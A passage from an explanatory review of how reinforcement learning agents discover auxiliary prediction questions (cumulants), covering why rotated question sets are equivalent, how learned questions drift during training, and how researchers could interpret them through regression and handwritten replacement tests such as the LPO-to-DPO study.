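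If all the rotated sets are equally useful, choosing the most readable one does not reduce performance. A training penalty that encourages readability could reduce it if the penalty also shrank or removed some of the cumulants, so it would be safer to rotate the cumulants only after training.

Another way to break the tie is to let each cumulant depend on only one slot, as in the object-based agent of Nath and colleagues. Its five questions shared a discount, but if the key and the door were in different slots, the network could not produce a cumulant that summed the two.

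### What an encoder takes from a set of questions

The mixing argument compares only sets that are rotations of each other. A more general theory describes which features an encoder learns from any set of predictions. In *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019) consider an environment with finitely many states and an encoder that can assign any features to any state but has fewer features than there are states. The agent estimates each target as a weighted sum of the features.

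The features with the lowest average squared error provably span the principal components of the set of targets, which are the few patterns across states that together best reproduce all the targets. If ten predictions all rise near the same door, one pattern may be enough to reproduce all ten, and the encoder need not represent any of them individually.

One finds these patterns by multiplying each target's value in one state by its value in another and summing the products over all the targets. Rotating the targets leaves every sum unchanged, so the plain and rotated questions about the key and the door lead to the same features.

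This theory implies that the space spanned by the cumulants matters more than any single cumulant. But if there are fewer features than questions, the size of each cumulant matters too. For example, doubling the door's cumulant leaves the span unchanged but quadruples the squared errors on its question, so the encoder becomes more accurate on that question and less accurate on others. If there are enough features to answer every question exactly, only the span matters. Veeriah and colleagues' encoder for Collect-Objects had 512 features and 128 questions, so in principle it had enough features for all of them.

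Bellemare and colleagues also tested how much the choice of set matters, using a grid of four rooms with 104 states and an encoder with 16 features. When the encoder learned to predict only one value function, its features showed roughly how far away the goal was and little else. Predicting the values of 1,000 random policies gave even worse features, because nearly all those policies avoided the goal. They then used 1,000 policies that each maximized value in some randomly chosen states and minimized it in others. The resulting features represented rooms, parts of rooms and paths between distant places, and an agent could use them to learn a good policy.

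A person could recognize some of those features on a map, although each of the 1,000 predictions was about an arbitrary combination of states. Obscure questions can evidently produce fairly readable features. The reverse is also possible, so the questions and the encoder have to be interpreted separately.

The theorem describes the best possible features and does not cover what an agent learns by bootstrapping. Le Lan and colleagues study bootstrapping for a fixed policy and one discount, again with separate features for every state. They show that the points where the features can stop changing depend on the cumulants only through GGᵀ, where G is a table with a row for each state and a column for each cumulant. Rotating the cumulants by a matrix R turns G into GR, and GR(GR)ᵀ = GRRᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ, so the rotation does not change those points. For agents that learn from complete returns without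 bootstrapping, Le Lan and colleagues prove directly that a family of rotated cumulants is equally good.

In a comparison of several kinds of random cumulants in the four-room grid, the best sets, when there were enough cumulants, had orthogonal members, which roughly means that the members didn't overlap. Orthogonality is a property of the whole set, so people can't check it by reading one cumulant at a time.

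The environment's transitions also shape the features. In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle and Rowland (2021) analyze an agent with infinitely many predictions and fixed heads. If all the predictions are of the ordinary value function and there is no reward, the features shrink to zero. With random cumulants, the features instead settle on patterns that depend on the cumulants' overall statistics and on which states tend to follow which. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) restates the result and describes these patterns as biased toward the main patterns in the environment's transitions. When Lyle and Rowland added random cumulants to an Atari agent, it generally did well in games with rare rewards, particularly *Montezuma's Revenge*, but its learning was unstable in *Seaquest*.

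These proofs leave out much of what happens in a real agent. A neural network can't assign features to each Atari screen independently, its policy keeps changing, and training stops before the features reach their ideal form. If two questions have the same theoretical value, the one the agent learns faster may therefore help more. The theory supports looking at the questions as a set, but it doesn't guarantee that two sets with the same span would lead to the same Atari score.

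### Questions that change during training

Veeriah and colleagues note that the cumulants change both because the question network is still learning and because the agent's changing policy leads to different observations.

Suppose a cumulant responds to a dark shape in the middle of the screen. Early in training, the door is the only dark shape the agent encounters, so a person who looks at the recordings calls the cumulant "door reached". Later the agent gets through the door and meets bats, which are also dark. The description is now wrong, even though the network's weights haven't changed, because the cumulant also responds to bats in the middle of the screen.

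The mixing argument suggests a third source of drift. If rotating the cumulants doesn't affect the main-task loss, that loss won't correct a small rotation. Noise in the meta-gradient could then gradually turn "key" into "mostly door" and "door" into "mostly key" without changing the score. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. A researcher could save the question network at several stages of training and compare the individual cumulants and their span across stages. If the span changed much less than the cumulants did, a description of the whole set would stay accurate longer than a list of 128 labels.

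An encoder's features can also drift when the questions stay the same. In one of Lyle and Rowland's four-room simulations, with 20 fixed predictions and trainable heads, a feature first varied smoothly from square to square and later settled into a jagged pattern. In the 57-game experiment, such a change would also have altered the cumulants, because the question network used the agent's features as input.

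Le Lan and colleagues give an extreme example with three states that follow each other in a circle. An encoder with two features never settles, because bootstrapping keeps rotating them. Yet on average over possible rewards, they are equally good for learning value functions throughout the rotation. A description of what each feature represents would soon be wrong, although the agent would be doing no better or worse.

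Policy changes also limit how long features remain useful. Lyle and Rowland calculated features for each policy in a series of improving policies on a chain of states. Features from one policy generally fitted another policy's value function less well the further apart the two policies were in the series. If a meta-gradient keeps adjusting questions to suit the current policy, some drift may be part of why they help.

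### Telling unexamined from unreadable

To test whether people could read the questions discovered on Atari, a researcher could record the cumulants during play and use regression to estimate each one as a weighted sum of quantities people can name, such as score changes and object positions. The researcher could then check how good the estimates were on data from new games.

The regression should use all the named quantities together. If the key and door events are equally common, rare and never simultaneous, the key alone explains about half the variance of the rotated cumulant a, while the two events together explain all of it. If a rotation had mixed 128 unrelated signals of equal size, one signal would on average explain less than 1 percent of a cumulant's variance. Someone who compared cumulants and events one pair at a time would conclude that the questions were unreadable, even though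 the full set was just a rotation of ordinary events.

Stock trading would be a convenient place to try this. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) adapts Veeriah and colleagues' design to an agent that trades 30 stocks. At each step, the agent observes 301 named quantities: its cash balance and, for each stock, the number of shares it holds, the closing price and eight standard indicators.

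On the stocks in the Dow Jones index, the agent built by Orra and colleagues had an average annual return of 21.8 percent over five runs, compared with 15.7 percent for the same kind of agent without the questions. On London stocks, the figures were 19.2 and 13.0 percent. The test period was only 15 months, and no comparison agent used random questions. Orra and colleagues analyze returns, trading decisions, risk, the number of questions and the unroll length, but not the meaning of the cumulants. A natural next step would be to regress the cumulants on the 301 observations and their changes over time.

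A researcher can also start from a named event and test whether some weighted sum of the cumulants reproduces it. If so, the event is in their span, even if no single question is about it. The researcher could then rotate the cumulants until each was near zero on as many steps as possible and inspect the results. For a and b, this would recover the key and the door. On Atari, it would be best to do this separately for groups of questions with similar discounts.

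Both methods need a control, as DiscoRL's probes did, so the researcher should run the same analysis on an untrained question network. A negative result would show only that the researcher's list didn't include the right quantities.

### Replacing a learned function with a written one

A description can fit a question well and still miss the part that helps the agent. To check, a researcher can write the description as code, use it in place of the learned question and see whether the agent still performs as well. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of test on a learned rule for changing a policy.

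They started with PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They replaced its fixed limit with a small neural network that computed a penalty, mainly from the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one and the advantage A, which measures how much better the action was than the policy's average. They trained this network by evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to the weights, trains agents with each version and shifts the weights toward the versions that led to better agents. They called the result LPO.

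Because the penalty depended on only two quantities, Lu and colleagues could draw the learned rule as a single map, in which they identified two main features. When an action turns out well, LPO encourages it less and less as its probability rises, whereas PPO stops encouraging it abruptly. When an action turns out badly, LPO lowers its probability at first but raises it again if it falls too far, so the agent still tries the action occasionally.

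The researchers then wrote a formula by hand with these two features and called it DPO:

$$f(r, A) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((r-1)A - 2\tanh((r-1)A/2)\big) & A \ge 0 \\ \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\log(r)A - 0.6\tanh(\log(r)A/0.6)\big) & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The agent maximizes rA minus this penalty. For an action with an advantage of 1, the upward push is 1 at its old probability, 0.79 when the probability has doubled and 0.18 when it has quadrupled. For an action with an advantage of −1, the push is downward when the probability has fallen to 90 percent of its old value, but upward when it has fallen to 50 percent.

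In simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, DPO matched LPO, so the formula had kept what mattered in the network. Both did better than PPO in most of the tasks, although Lu and colleagues had trained LPO on only one of the tasks and did not retune any settings for the others. The map also contained sharp spikes near r = 1, but adding them to the formula brought no improvement, so the researchers suspect that most were accidents of how they had set up the network. They could not have told from the map alone that the spikes were unimportant.

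The designers made this rule easy to read by giving the network few inputs, partly so that they could analyze it, and by starting it close to PPO, which they already understood. A version that started from scratch did much worse than LPO. By contrast, a cumulant on Atari can depend on tens of thousands of pixels, so nobody can draw it as one map. The study is good evidence that replacement is a useful test, but it offers little evidence on whether a question network would pass.

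It would be important to replace the whole set of discovered questions at once. If a researcher replaced a and b one at a time with the nearest single event, both could become "key", since each is as closely related to the key as to the door. The agent would then have no question about the door, and its score might fall even though "key" and "door" together would have worked perfectly.

A fair test would need at least three new agents. One would learn from the discovered questions, frozen as they were at the end of training. The second would learn from the handwritten replacements, and the third from the same number of random questions. If the second agent matched the first and both beat the third, the replacements would have captured what was useful about the discovered questions. If the first agent did much worse than the agent that originally discovered the questions, it probably mattered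 that the questions changed during training, and the researcher would need to write a different set for each stage.

None of the papers on question networks discussed here reports a replacement test, and neither Veeriah and colleagues nor Nath and colleagues report a regression on named quantities or an analysis of the cumulants' span. Nath and colleagues wrote their handwritten questions to suit the task, not to imitate what the agent had discovered, so those questions were not replacements. Collect-Objects would be a good place to start, because its questions share a discount and are easy to map.
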